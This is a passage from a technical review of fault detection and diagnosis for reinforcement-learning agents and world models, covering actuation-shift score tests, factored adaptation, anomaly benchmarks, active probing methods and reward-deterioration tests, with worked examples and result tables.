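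This agent keeps learning, so its loss drifts even when the world stays the same. Yang therefore compares each loss value with the average and spread of roughly the previous hundred, and feeds the deviation into a CUSUM test. In three runs with a simulated walking robot, the alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, and never before. The program checks the loss once every 100 frames, so detection took about two to ten readings. However, slow wear might never cause an alarm, because the baseline would shift along with the loss.

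Yang also halved the strength of the motors. In those runs the agent's response began at the known moment of the change, so the detection times apply only to gravity. The alarm cannot distinguish a change in gravity from weak motors or a biased joint sensor, because both of these would presumably raise the same loss. The sensor would affect the loss because the model's inputs here are joint readings instead of images.

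Yang's agent responds by discarding most of its stored experience and relearning the dynamics from new data. These are the average returns between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after each change:

| Change | Keep all old experience | Start a new dynamics model | Discard old experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The same response works for both changes, so the agent does not need to know which one occurred. But when gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept all its old experience recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded it reached about 716. Yang also assumes that the change affects how states evolve, not how observations depend on them, and so leaves the encoder, which turns observations into latent states, unchanged. A sensor fault would violate that assumption but trigger the same alarm.

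*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) also uses DreamerV3 to adapt without a diagnosis. A physical model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in its dynamics, and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to reality. This restores the driving but does not identify what needs repair.

### The errors that an actuator fault can cause

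In *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep only the part of the residual that an actuator fault could have caused. Their robots use a frozen world model to plan. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent vector of D numbers, and a predictor estimates the next vector from recent vectors and a short block of actions. The planner tries many action sequences in the model, and the robot carries out the beginning of the best one. If an axis is miscalibrated, the robot's movement differs from the plan, and the model's predictions don't account for the difference.

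The team describes such a fault, which they call an actuation shift, as a matrix T(δ) that multiplies every command. The parameter δ has K components. For movement in a plane, K = 4: a rotation, a change in overall strength, a difference in strength between the two axes, and a shear, which slants the movement. For movement in three dimensions, K = 6: three strengths and three rotations.

Because the action is an input to the predictor, a program can calculate what the model would have predicted if the robot had carried out T(δ) times the command. Differentiating this prediction gives a matrix J with one column for each component of δ. Each column is the direction in which a small shift of that kind moves the latent vector. The residual r is then approximately

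r = Jδ + ε

where ε is the model's own error. Its covariance Σ, which describes how large the errors are and how they vary together, comes from healthy runs. Two quantities follow for each transition:

- the score, s = JᵀΣ⁻¹r, which measures how well the residual matches each kind of shift
- the information matrix, F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, which measures how much a transition can reveal about each kind

The program adds these up over a window to get S and F, and raises an alarm if

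Λ = SᵀF⁻¹S / κ

exceeds a threshold. In a healthy system Λ averages K. The constant κ, also fitted to healthy runs, corrects for the fact that the model's errors are more variable in total than independent errors would be. The first estimate of the shift is F⁻¹S. The program improves it by recalculating J and the residual at the new estimate, five times in all.

Suppose the latent vector has only three numbers, each with an independent error of variance 1, and only one kind of shift is possible, with J = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The residual is (0.5, 0.9, 3.0). Its squared length is 10.06, mostly because of the third number, which this shift cannot affect. The score leaves that number out and is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02. The information is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the estimated shift is 1.02. If twenty transitions in a row had this residual, Λ would be 20.8, compared with a healthy average of 1.

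With one kind of fault, S and F are the sums d and a from Willsky's likelihood ratio test, so S²/F is the same score as d²/a. Willsky calculated the expected trace of a fault from known equations, whereas ACTUS gets it by differentiating a neural network. Li and colleagues trace their version of the test to the local approach to fault detection, which Albert Benveniste, Michèle Basseville and George Moustakides set out in 1987. The local approach tests for small departures from a healthy model by differentiating the model with respect to its own parameters. But ACTUS differentiates with respect to a change in the actions, so it does not matter that the network's millions of parameters have no physical meaning.

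### Why the total error misses small shifts

The obvious alternative is the total error, the sum of rᵀΣ⁻¹r over the window. To compare the two, we can measure how far a shift moves the latent vector, δ, in standard deviations of the model's error in a typical transition. Suppose δ = 0.5, the latent vector has D = 200 numbers, the window has n = 20 transitions, and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

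In a healthy system, the total error averages nD = 4,000, with a standard deviation of √(2nD), or about 89. The shift adds nδ² = 5, which is only 0.06 standard deviations. The score in the direction of the shift moves by δ√n, or 2.2 standard deviations. The shift is clearer in the score because the score uses only a few directions, which contain the whole signal, and so avoids most of the noise that the total error adds from all 200 directions.

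Li and colleagues compare how sensitive each measure is to a small increase in the shift. The total error grows at a rate of 2nδ per unit of shift. Dividing this rate by the total error's standard deviation gives √n · √(2δ²/D), while the corresponding figure for the score is √n. The total error is therefore only √(2δ²/D) times as sensitive as the score, or 0.05 times in the example. Comparing how far each measure moves under the full shift, 0.06 and 2.2, gives half that ratio, because the total error depends on the square of δ. Smaller shifts and longer latent vectors both make the total error even less sensitive relative to the score.

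The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty window scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team's approximate formula for Λ is

AUROC = Φ( λ / (2√(K + λ)) ),  λ = nδ²/κ

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With κ = 1 and four kinds of shift, the example gives about 0.80. The same formula with nD in place of K gives the total error about 0.52.

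In practice the total error can do even worse than this, because it also contains the model's systematic errors. A shift that happens to cancel one of these errors improves the predictions. The total error may also fall when an actuator weakens, because the robot moves less and there is less movement to predict. On the weakest shifts in the team's tests, the total error's AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.60.

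### Detecting, correcting and naming the shift

The tests applied 254 shifts in three simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), and handling a cube with a robot arm (Cube). With windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUROC was always within 0.05 of the theoretical value. This close match is arguably more useful than a high score, because it lets engineers work out from healthy data alone how small a shift they will be able to detect.

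After an alarm, the program multiplies each planned command by the inverse of the estimated shift. These were the success rates:

| Planner | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.873 | 0.520 |
| Shift, no correction | 0.650 | 0.378 |
| Shift, best of five methods that adapt the world model | 0.673 | 0.391 |
| Shift, corrected by ACTUS | 0.862 | 0.432 |
| Shift, true value supplied at the first chance to correct | 0.864 | 0.440 |

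The shifts hardly affected performance in TwoRoom, so there was almost no loss to recover. On both other tasks, four of the five adaptation methods did worse than no correction. The researchers suggest that these methods, which fit many parameters to few transitions, may build the actuator fault into the model of the world. That would be the same mistake as retraining a working policy to compensate for a biased thermometer.

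Detection is necessary here too, because without the alarm the program would correct for shifts that exist only in its estimate. Such corrections lowered success on the healthy Cube task by 7.5 percentage points. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reports that a related method, which adds the prediction error from one action to the prediction for another, also reduces success when the cause of the error does not persist. That method works better for a steady push, which affects every action in nearly the same way, than for a weak motor, whose effect depends on the command. The leftover error is second-order for the push and first-order for the motor.

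ACTUS also benefited from pooling data from 50 episodes that shared the same fault, which usually let it correct the shift after the first block of actions. On Cube, a single robot running episodes one after another took up to sixteen episodes to reach 86% of the improvement possible with the true shift.

To identify the fault, the program multiplies each component of the estimated shift by the square root of that component's information, √Fₖₖ, and reports the component with the largest scaled value, ignoring sign. In tests that combined two components at a time, it identified the dominant one in 22 of 24 cases on PushT, 22 of 24 on TwoRoom and 15 of 16 on Cube.

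Rotation and shear are the easiest pair to confuse. A small rotation turns the command (x, y) into (x − ay, y + ax), and a shear can turn it into (x + ay, y + ax). If the robot moves mostly along the x axis, y is close to zero and both give approximately (x, ax). The two columns of J are then nearly parallel, as with the sensor and actuator faults in the F-16 model. Commands in more varied directions would distinguish rotation from shear.

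### A robot arm and the limit set by its sessions

The team also tested ACTUS on a real arm with a world model trained on the arm's own camera images. They turned the base joint by 10° without the joint's sensor registering it. The program estimated a rotation of 10.1° from the wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the variation between repeated healthy movements. In another test, the team drew three shifts at random and kept them sealed until the session. The program's corrections achieved 92–94% of the improvement possible with the true values.

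However, more data cannot make the method arbitrarily sensitive, because a healthy arm's behaviour varies between sessions and an unusual session looks like a small shift. Li and colleagues prove that the information about a shift within one session cannot exceed Ω⁻¹, where Ω is the variance between healthy sessions. Suppose healthy sessions differ by a standard deviation of 2° and rotation is the only possible fault. For a shift of 2°, λ is at most 2²/2² = 1, so the AUROC is at most about 0.64, even after a million episodes.

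A healthy recording from the same session removes this limit, and the team used such recordings for the arm. This is practical in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when the fault begins. In deployment, it helps only if the fault appears partway through a session, because there is no healthy recording if the arm is already faulty when someone switches it on.

### When the actuator is not at fault

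All the shifts in these tests altered actions, and ACTUS treats any fault it identifies as one of this kind. A wrist camera that had slipped by 10° in its mount could make the arm's movements appear rotated, much as the faulty base joint did, and ACTUS might then try to correct an arm that was moving properly.

As a safeguard, the program subtracts κΛ from the total error, and an unusually large remainder suggests a disturbance that no actuation shift can explain. A slipped camera would probably raise this remainder, because the whole picture changes along with the apparent direction of movement. But the remainder is also a total error over almost every dimension, so it is insensitive to small disturbances for the reasons given above. It also does not indicate what the disturbance is. ACTUS is therefore good at distinguishing one actuator fault from another, but it has not been shown to distinguish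 an actuator fault from a camera fault.

### Models with a separate factor for each cause

A model can represent the different causes separately from the start. AdaRL, the 2021 method of Huang and colleagues, learns from several training environments at once and describes each one with three sets of numbers:

- θˢ in the dynamics, s′ = f(s, a, θˢ)
- θᵒ in the observation function, o = g(s, θᵒ)
- θʳ in the reward function, r = h(s, a, θʳ)

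Each function also includes random noise. The functions are the same in all environments, and only the factors differ. In a new environment, the program keeps the networks fixed and estimates the factors from a small sample. In principle, the diagnosis is then the factor that has changed.

There is some evidence that the factors have the intended meaning. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the estimated factors for gravity and image noise were linear functions of the true values. The factor for the cart's mass changed in only one direction as the mass increased, but not linearly. The method also adapted well in the video game Pong. With the screen turned by an angle within the range covered in training, it scored 18.97 on average after 50 samples, compared with 6.18 for a single model trained on all the environments together.

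These scores do not measure how often the right factor changes. A program could attribute a camera fault to the dynamics and still play well, because the relabelled world is equivalent for control. The researchers' proof about identifying changes does not cover learning from images, where the division between θᵒ and θˢ depends on the networks, the training environments and a penalty that favours few changes. An engineer would also need training environments in which the camera, the motors and the reward had each varied, so that the model could learn what such changes look like.

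AdaRL's successor, *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022), includes factors for only two of the three causes, the dynamics and the reward, but lets them change over time, including during an episode. The paper extends AdaRL's proof to these changing factors. The method can also learn from images, but the researchers point out that the proof then no longer holds. In tests with a simulated running robot, they changed the wind, gravity and target speed, separately and together. Keeping the factors separate contributed more to the return than any other part of the design. Learning which variables affect which takes a lot of computation, and the researchers say this limits how far the method scales.

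*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) presents a related method that first detects and characterises a shift, then adds state variables if needed and removes unnecessary connections. Like its predecessors, the method is designed to help an agent adapt, so it diagnoses the shift only as a way to increase the agent's return.

### What the benchmarks score

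Benchmarks for anomalies in reinforcement learning could test diagnosis directly, but the recent ones mostly test detection. The benchmark by Mittag and colleagues applies eight detectors to a simulated moon lander with eight state readings. The best detector for each anomaly achieved the following AUROC:

| Anomaly | Type of change | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled readings | Observation | Statistics of a time window | 0.998–0.999 |
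| Readings suddenly offset and more variable | Observation | Density of normal states | 0.997 |
| Delayed readings | Observation | Ensemble of dynamics models | 0.697 |
| Engine command stuck | Dynamics | Density of normal states | 0.919 |
| All movements too large | Dynamics | Ensemble of dynamics models | 0.927 |
| Movements gradually become too large | Dynamics | Ensemble of dynamics models | 0.869 |
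| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Dynamics | Ensemble of dynamics models | 0.636 |

Since different detectors do best on different anomalies, the pattern of their scores might help identify the cause. The benchmark does not test this, and none of its anomalies changes the reward.

The observation faults are also unrealistic because the researchers added them to recordings of healthy flights, so the policy never reacted to the false readings. In a real lander, a false reading would change the next action and then the true state. The near-perfect scores for noisy sensors, and any signature derived from these recordings, may therefore not carry over to deployment.

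A high AUROC does not guarantee a timely alarm. The ensemble of dynamics models had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its alarm threshold was the highest error in a set of healthy recordings, and the error at most faulty steps stayed below it.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier benchmarks that distinguish "sensory" anomalies, which affect observations, from "semantic" ones, which affect the dynamics. The benchmarks only require detecting that an anomaly of either type is present. The paper's detector uses two features of each sensor's recent readings, the average and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the others. It needs about 600 times less computation than an earlier detector that used 794 features, and is about five percentage points more accurate on average. The researchers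 conclude that many anomalies affect an agent's record in related ways. That makes detection easier but isolation harder, because causes that change both features in the same way can't be told apart.

Definitions for the missing labels already exist. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives separate formulas for changes in observation, in dynamics and in how a policy is implemented. The last category includes agent-side changes such as rounding the policy's weights to run on cheaper hardware. A world model that takes the logged action as input cannot detect this rounding, just as the heated room's residual could not detect the software update.

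*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing explanations. It compares how the same robot policies fail in a reference environment and in seven learned world models. Experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. In one set of simulated tasks, the models' frequencies for these two types differed from the reference environment's by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Repeating the runs in the reference environment gave a difference of only 6.1 points.

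The models also predicted failures at the wrong stages of a task. When one policy sorted blocks by size, 66% of the reference runs failed at grasping the small block and 16% at placing it. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%. The models usually made policies look too robust. In 400 of the 420 comparisons where a small change to the scene altered the success rate, they underestimated the size of the effect.

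These results suggest that if a learned model replaced the exact simulator Natan and colleagues used to replay a run under each suspected fault, the imagined run could fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. WorldFailBench also does not label underlying causes, so a dropped cup counts as an execution error whether the gripper was weak or the camera was biased.

### What gets harder with more dimensions

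One way to scale up classical fault isolation would be to give each component of the latent vector its own residual and threshold. With 1,000 independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Reducing it to 5% would require raising each threshold from about 3.3 to 4.1 standard deviations, so the tests would miss more small faults. The components of a real latent vector are not independent, which changes the figure, but the problem remains. A strongly isolating table protects against missing alarms but not extra ones, so a single false alarm among the 1,000 residuals can prevent an exact match.

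Testing a few fault directions avoids most of this, and adding more directions reduces sensitivity surprisingly little. Li and colleagues calculate that an AUROC of 0.75 requires a λ of 3.6 with four directions and 4.2 with six. Their approximate formula gives about 14 with a hundred, so a shift would need to be only about twice as large as with four directions, or the window four times as long.

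Choosing the directions is harder. ACTUS can calculate them because the action is an input to the model. Engineers could treat some camera faults similarly, by slightly rotating or brightening the images before they reach the encoder and measuring how the residual changes. But a typical world model has no input for friction, payload or gravity, so those directions would have to come from a simulator, from varied training environments as in AdaRL, or from knowledge of the machine. Niggemann describes two other learned methods that depend on such knowledge. One needs a list of which signals belong to which subsystem, and the other needs the links between components.

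Even a complete list of directions may contain parallel ones. A joint sensor that does not depend on the camera might separate these, but a sharper camera would not.

The model's systematic errors also limit the test, because more data averages out only random errors. The latent vector may also lack the relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot whose world model learns only from colour images. An ordinary camera does not measure heat, so an overheating pan could produce no residual until there was a visible sign, such as smoke.

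## Experiments that probe the agent to find the cause

A fault in a part that the agent never uses may leave no trace. Experiments on the agent can reveal such faults and tell apart causes that look alike in routine operation, but these experiments take time and can be dangerous.

### Faults in parts the agent does not use

Suppose a robot arm slides boxes along a table without ever turning its wrist, and the wrist motor loses 65% of its strength. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes such a fault as a gain g that multiplies one component of the action:

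P_damaged(s′ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ, …) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, g·aᵢ, …)

Here aᵢ is the command to the wrist and g is 0.35. The policy always sets aᵢ to 0, and 0.35 × 0 is still 0, so the arm moves exactly as before. The change is dormant, which means that under the current policy π₀

Pr(record | healthy, π₀) = Pr(record | damaged, π₀)

for every possible record of states and actions. No statistic computed from such a record can reveal the fault, however long the record is. This remains true until the arm gets a task that involves turning boxes over.

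The same problem arises, less severely, when a policy uses a part only a little. If the part responds in proportion to its commands and the noise stays constant, the evidence in each step grows with the square of the command. A joint that receives commands a tenth as strong therefore needs a hundred times as many steps to provide the same evidence. Feedback can also hide faults. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a controller partly compensates for the deviations that a fault causes.

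### Choosing inputs that expose faults

In active fault diagnosis, control engineers choose inputs that reveal faults, often by adding a small extra signal to the normal commands. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) compares this to lightly tapping the brakes to expose a fault that normal driving would hide.

The strictest methods guarantee a diagnosis if the noise has a known limit. *ZETA* (2025), a software library, designs a sequence of inputs for which the candidate models' possible outputs do not overlap, so the measured outputs can match only one model. Without a known noise limit, engineers can only choose inputs that make the models' predicted outputs as different as possible.

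Kong and colleagues choose the input that maximises the geometric mean of the distances between the predictions of each pair of candidate faults, measured relative to the noise. Suppose one input gives distances of 0, 10 and 10 for three pairs, and another gives 3, 3 and 3. The ordinary average is higher for the first input, even though that input leaves two faults indistinguishable. The geometric mean is 0 for the first input and 3 for the second, so the second is chosen.

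One experiment used a simulated Mars satellite that either was healthy or had lost torque around one of its three axes. With the normal attitude controller, diagnosis failed in more than 45% of trials, even when the diagnosis program used long windows of data. When the program chose the control inputs instead, failures fell rapidly, though less so when it could use only half of the available torque.

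The program can also report that none of its candidate faults fits. In a separate test with two water tanks, 20% of trials had a fault or condition that was not among the candidates. The full program's failure rate approached zero as the window grew, while the rate for a version that could not reject candidates ended up at 20%.

Many faults vary in severity, so no finite list covers them. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) presents a method that chooses inputs to shrink a continuous set of possible faults. Zaccaria and colleagues instead trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose inputs for three simulated water tanks, whose two actuators could each lose any fraction of their strength. The agent received a higher reward when a separate program estimated the faults accurately. Training allowed water levels to be more than 10 cm off target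 in up to 15% of time steps on average.

Learned probing estimated the faults with an expected squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.039 for a simple controller with random disturbances added to its commands. But the levels were outside the tolerance in about 12% of steps with learned probing, and almost never with the simple controller. The researchers had also restricted the actuators to mostly positive inputs, because random disturbances would have been close to optimal with symmetric limits. Learned probing therefore seems most useful when a machine's limits make random probing inefficient.

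### Matching a test motion to a fault

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* applies active diagnosis to dormant faults in trained agents. Its method, EG-MPT, has to find a weak actuator before anyone knows the agent's next task. It starts with a library of short test motions, each of which pulses one joint. For each motion, learned models predict the response x̂₀ of a healthy robot and the response x̂₁ of a robot whose joint has only 35% of its strength. After a test with the actual response x, the program computes

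r = x − x̂₀,  h = x̂₁ − x̂₀,  S = (r · h) / ‖h‖

The vector r is a residual, and h is the trace that the fault should leave. The matched-response score S is high when r points in the direction of h, much like the score in Willsky's likelihood ratio test.

Dividing S by ‖h‖ gives the size of the fault. Suppose a pulse turns a healthy wrist by 10° and a wrist at 35% strength by 3.5°. A turn of 6.75° is halfway between those two angles, which suggests the wrist is at 67.5% strength.

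To locate the fault, the program sorts each score into one of five bins. Labelled practice runs show how often each bin C occurs under each hypothesis H, which is either "healthy" or one particular weak joint. Bayes' rule then updates the probability b of each hypothesis:

b_new(H) ∝ p(C | H) · b(H)

For example, suppose the program assigns a probability of 80% to "healthy" and 10% each to a weak wrist and a weak elbow. A wrist test gives a result in a bin where results fall 90% of the time with a weak wrist and 5% of the time otherwise. The probability of a weak wrist rises to 67%. If an independent second test gives the same result, it rises to 97%.

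The program chooses the motion with the largest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost. The risk gives more weight to joints that future tasks are likely to need. The program updates its estimate of a joint's strength only when the bin favours a fault there over a healthy robot, and it never uses this estimate to decide which joint is weak. A bad model of fault size therefore provably cannot change which joint the program identifies.

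After an alarm, the program can use up to two more motions to refine the estimate, and then adjusts its commands to compensate. For each future task, it predicts the repaired policy's mean return μ and standard deviation σ, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If μ − 3σ is below 0.85, it abstains from using the repaired policy and uses a fallback policy instead. A predicted return of 0.95 is good enough if σ is 0.02, but not if σ is 0.05. The program still makes a diagnosis when it abstains, and it decides separately for each task, so it can use the repaired policy for one task and the fallback for another with the same uncertain fault.

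### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used six robots from the MuJoCo simulator, with 250 trials each. In about 80% of trials, one unused joint dropped to 35% strength. Seven competing methods, including random probing and a fixed schedule, used the same test motions and calibration data. These are the percentages of faults that led to an alarm:

| Robot | Joints that could be weak | EG-MPT | Best competitor |
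|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

There was time for only about three to seven probes between the fault and the next task, which probably explains the poor result for Humanoid. When the researchers varied the number of opportunities to probe on four of the robots, EG-MPT detected 19.8% of faults with two opportunities, 47.5% with four and 68.9% with six.

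The study does not report how often EG-MPT identified the right joint. The closest measure is the error in the weak joint's estimated strength, which averaged 0.151 on four robots, compared with 0.227 for the best competitor. A program that always estimated the joint to be at full strength would have had an error of 0.65, so EG-MPT must often have lowered its estimate for the right joint. On Hopper, EG-MPT detected no more faults than the best competitor but achieved a return of 0.994 instead of 0.892, probably because it estimated the size of the faults more accurately.

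Each probe lasted eight time steps and carried a penalty of 0.01 per step. On the same four robots, the average delay before an alarm was 14.9 rounds, or about three probes, compared with 17.0 rounds for the best competing method. Choosing the next probe carefully helped little, and in tests on eleven smaller simulated machines, its benefit was too small to measure on any one of them. The rule for when to update the strength estimate helped much more.

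EG-MPT was less successful in several other tests:

- With mild faults, the expected trace was close to the noise. For simulated walkers with joints at 65% strength, the method did no better than its best competitors.
- A battery pack's response was not proportional to the size of the fault, which biased the estimates. EG-MPT ranked fifth of eight at compensating for faults there.
- In an inventory simulation where suppliers delivered only part of each order, it wrongly declared 4.1% to 7.8% of contracts ready. The best competitor's rate was at most 1.1%.
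- The lower bounds on return should fail at most 10% of the time. They failed 15.4% of the time on four MuJoCo robots and 26.7% on walkers with fault sizes that the calibration had not covered.

All the tests were simulations, and the method assumes that at most one part has changed. The candidates in the robot tests were all actuators, but a sensor that reports only 35% of the wrist's rotation could produce the same response as a weak motor. If the wrist turns in proportion to its commands and that sensor is the only source of evidence, the relabelling proof implies that no choice of test motions can distinguish the two faults.

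### A defective agent or an impossible task

Engineers can also vary the task and the surroundings. Mehta and colleagues built a program, AIProbe, that compares an agent with an independent planner. It generates 10,000 combinations of settings and tasks by dividing the range of each adjustable property, such as an obstacle's position, into equal intervals and sampling from every interval. The planner then tries sequences of actions in the simulator without using the agent's policy or model.

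The researchers tested each original agent and three deliberately defective versions, whose observations lacked important information, whose reward omitted or misweighted something important, or both. The last four columns count failures on tasks that the planner could solve:

| Simulation | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Original agent | Missing observation | Wrong reward | Both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
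| Aircraft avoiding collisions | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Three agents covering landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

In the lava grid, all 2,138 failures were the agent's fault, since the original agent had none. But the three defects produced identical counts, so the counts do not show which defect caused them. AIProbe is not meant to identify the defect, because Mehta and colleagues consider separating agent errors from impossible tasks a necessary first step. The aircraft results also show that a defect does not always increase failures, since the defective agents flew faster and so avoided some collisions.

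The planner is the main limitation. In Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, leaving them undecided. It could not assess a two-legged walker at all because the walker's simulator is not fully deterministic.

AIProbe's two categories do not separate all four causes in the heated room. If engineers reproduced each change in a simulator, the worn heater would make the task impossible, since even full power would leave the room at 18 °C. The biased thermometer, the owner's new target and the software update would all count as agent errors, because a planner that knows the true temperature could still succeed. The simulator must also include whatever changed in the real world. Otherwise, the planner may find a route through an aisle that a pallet actually blocks.

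### A probe for each cause

None of these studies tests all four causes, but their designs suggest a way to do so. Each cause changes one of four functions, so an engineer can fix the inputs of that function and check its output. In the heated room, the probes could look like this:

| Suspect | What to hold fixed | Probe | Healthy result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, O(o \| s) | A known scene | Put the thermometer in ice water | 0 °C | 2 °C |
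| Dynamics, P(s′ \| s, a) | A known state and action | Command 1,000 W on a freezing day and measure the settled temperature with a checked thermometer | 10 °C | 9 °C |
| Reward, R(s, a) | A repeated state and action | Ask the owner to score a room at 20 °C again | 10 points | 8 points |
| Agent, π(a \| o) | A replayed log | Give the policy a stored reading of 18 °C | 2,000 W | 1,800 W |

Ideally, each probe responds to only one cause, so that the table can also identify several simultaneous changes. The ice water provides knowledge of the true state that does not come from the suspect sensor, which the relabelling proof assumes is unavailable. For a camera, a printed test chart in a fixed position could serve the same purpose.

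It makes sense to start by replaying a log, because this doesn't require the agent to act. If the policy has a memory, the replay must include the earlier observations and restore the memory's starting contents. If the policy chooses actions at random, the engineer has to compare probabilities or use the same random numbers as the original run. The sensor should be tested before the dynamics, because a biased thermometer could make a healthy heater look faulty.

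A probe can still miss a fault or blame the wrong part. A thermometer that drifts only when warm would pass the ice-water test. A robot carrying an unrecorded heavy load would fail the dynamics test even if its motors worked, so someone should unload it first. The reward probe works only if a person or system can still score the chosen state and action, and some rewards become visible only when the agent deliberately explores.

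### The cost of probing in service

Probing takes a machine away from its work and may endanger it. EG-MPT's robot tests began each motion from a saved state, which a simulator can restore exactly but a real robot can only approximate. If the agent keeps learning, probing may change its policy unless the engineer keeps the test data out of its training.

Stronger probes make the diagnosis more accurate, but the gains diminish. On three of the simulated robots, raising the pulse amplitude from 0.10 to 0.25 reduced EG-MPT's error in estimated strength from 0.258 to 0.193 and raised the return on faulty robots from 0.889 to 0.925. A further increase to 0.35 reduced the error to 0.178 but hardly changed the return. On a physical machine, the strongest pulse might not be worth the extra wear.

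A limit on the average disturbance is not enough where a single mistake could be disastrous. Zaccaria and colleagues warn that their agent could often exceed its tolerance in some situations and offset this by staying below the tolerance in others. Safety is also hard to predict during a diagnosis, because nobody yet knows how the damaged machine will respond.

Spacecraft have traditionally avoided this problem by entering a safe mode while people on the ground diagnose the fault, as Ragan (2025) explains in *Planning for an Uncertain Future*. Waiting doesn't help a spacecraft that is about to collide with something, so Ragan, Rivière and colleagues (2024) developed s-FEAST, described in *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance*. It searches a tree of possible futures for informative test actions that keep the probability of danger low. They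 tested it on a robotic spacecraft simulator, a hovering robot on a nearly frictionless floor, while the robot was on a collision course with a model comet. s-FEAST identified the fault and avoided the collision.

Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* describes s-FEAST mainly as an emergency response, but notes that a spacecraft could also run it before a risky manoeuvre. Testing in advance seems especially suitable for dormant faults. The robot arm, for example, could test its wrist over an empty table before accepting a job that involves turning boxes over.

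## Tests and cases in which the reward changed

Almost all the faults in the tests so far were in sensors, actuators or the dynamics. Reward changes are harder to diagnose with classical methods because an industrial plant has no reward signal, and many deployed agents don't log one either. A frozen policy acts the same whether or not the reward has changed, so most of the available evidence comes from agents with logged rewards and from agents in training, where a changed reward alters the policy.

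### A new score, a broken meter and a change of mind

Suppose a program logs the heated room's hourly score, using its own thermometer and a stored target of 20 °C. The policy is holding the room at exactly 20 °C when one of three things happens:

| Event | Logged score | Score the owner would give | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner enters a new target of 18 °C in the scoring program | 8 | 8 | Give the policy the new target |
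| The scoring program's thermometer starts to read 2 °C too high | 8 | 10 | Recalibrate that thermometer and leave the policy alone |
| The owner comes to prefer 18 °C but doesn't update the program | 10 | 8 | Update both the scoring program and the policy |

The new target and the faulty thermometer produce the same log, and the owner's change of mind does not show up in it. To tell the three causes apart, the engineer can measure the room with a checked thermometer and score that temperature with both the current scoring program and a saved copy of the old one. If the two scores differ, somebody has changed the program. If they match each other but not the log, the fault is in the measurement or the logging. If both match the log, the engineer has to ask the owner whether they now want something different.

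A wrong diagnosis does more damage when the agent keeps learning. With the faulty thermometer, the agent would learn to hold the room at 18 °C because the logged reward there is a perfect 10, even though the owner would rate that temperature 8.

### Detecting that rewards have fallen

The simplest use of a logged reward is to detect when it drops. Ido Greenberg and Shie Mannor developed a test for this in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Comparing average returns wastes information, because the rewards within an episode are correlated and some steps are much noisier than others. In a simulated pendulum task, the reward variance differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude.

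The test uses recordings of healthy episodes, each T steps long, to estimate the covariance matrix Σ₀ of the rewards within an episode. For new rewards X it computes the weighted sum

s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X

and raises an alarm if s is too low. Here 1 is a vector of ones, and Σ contains a copy of Σ₀ for each episode. If the steps are independent, each reward's weight is one divided by its variance, so noisy steps count for less. If the rewards are normally distributed and all of them fall by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fall more often.

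The advantage over the average return does not depend on normality, provided there are many episodes. For a drop of δ at every step over K episodes, the chances of detection are approximately

- Φ(q + δ√K · T/√(1ᵀΣ₀1)) for the average return
- Φ(q + δ√K · √(1ᵀΣ₀⁻¹1)) for the weighted sum

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and q is −1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Take an episode of two independent steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and suppose both rewards fall by 1. After nine episodes, the average return has a 15% chance of revealing the fall, and the weighted sum has a 91% chance. The average would need about 25 times as many episodes to do equally well.

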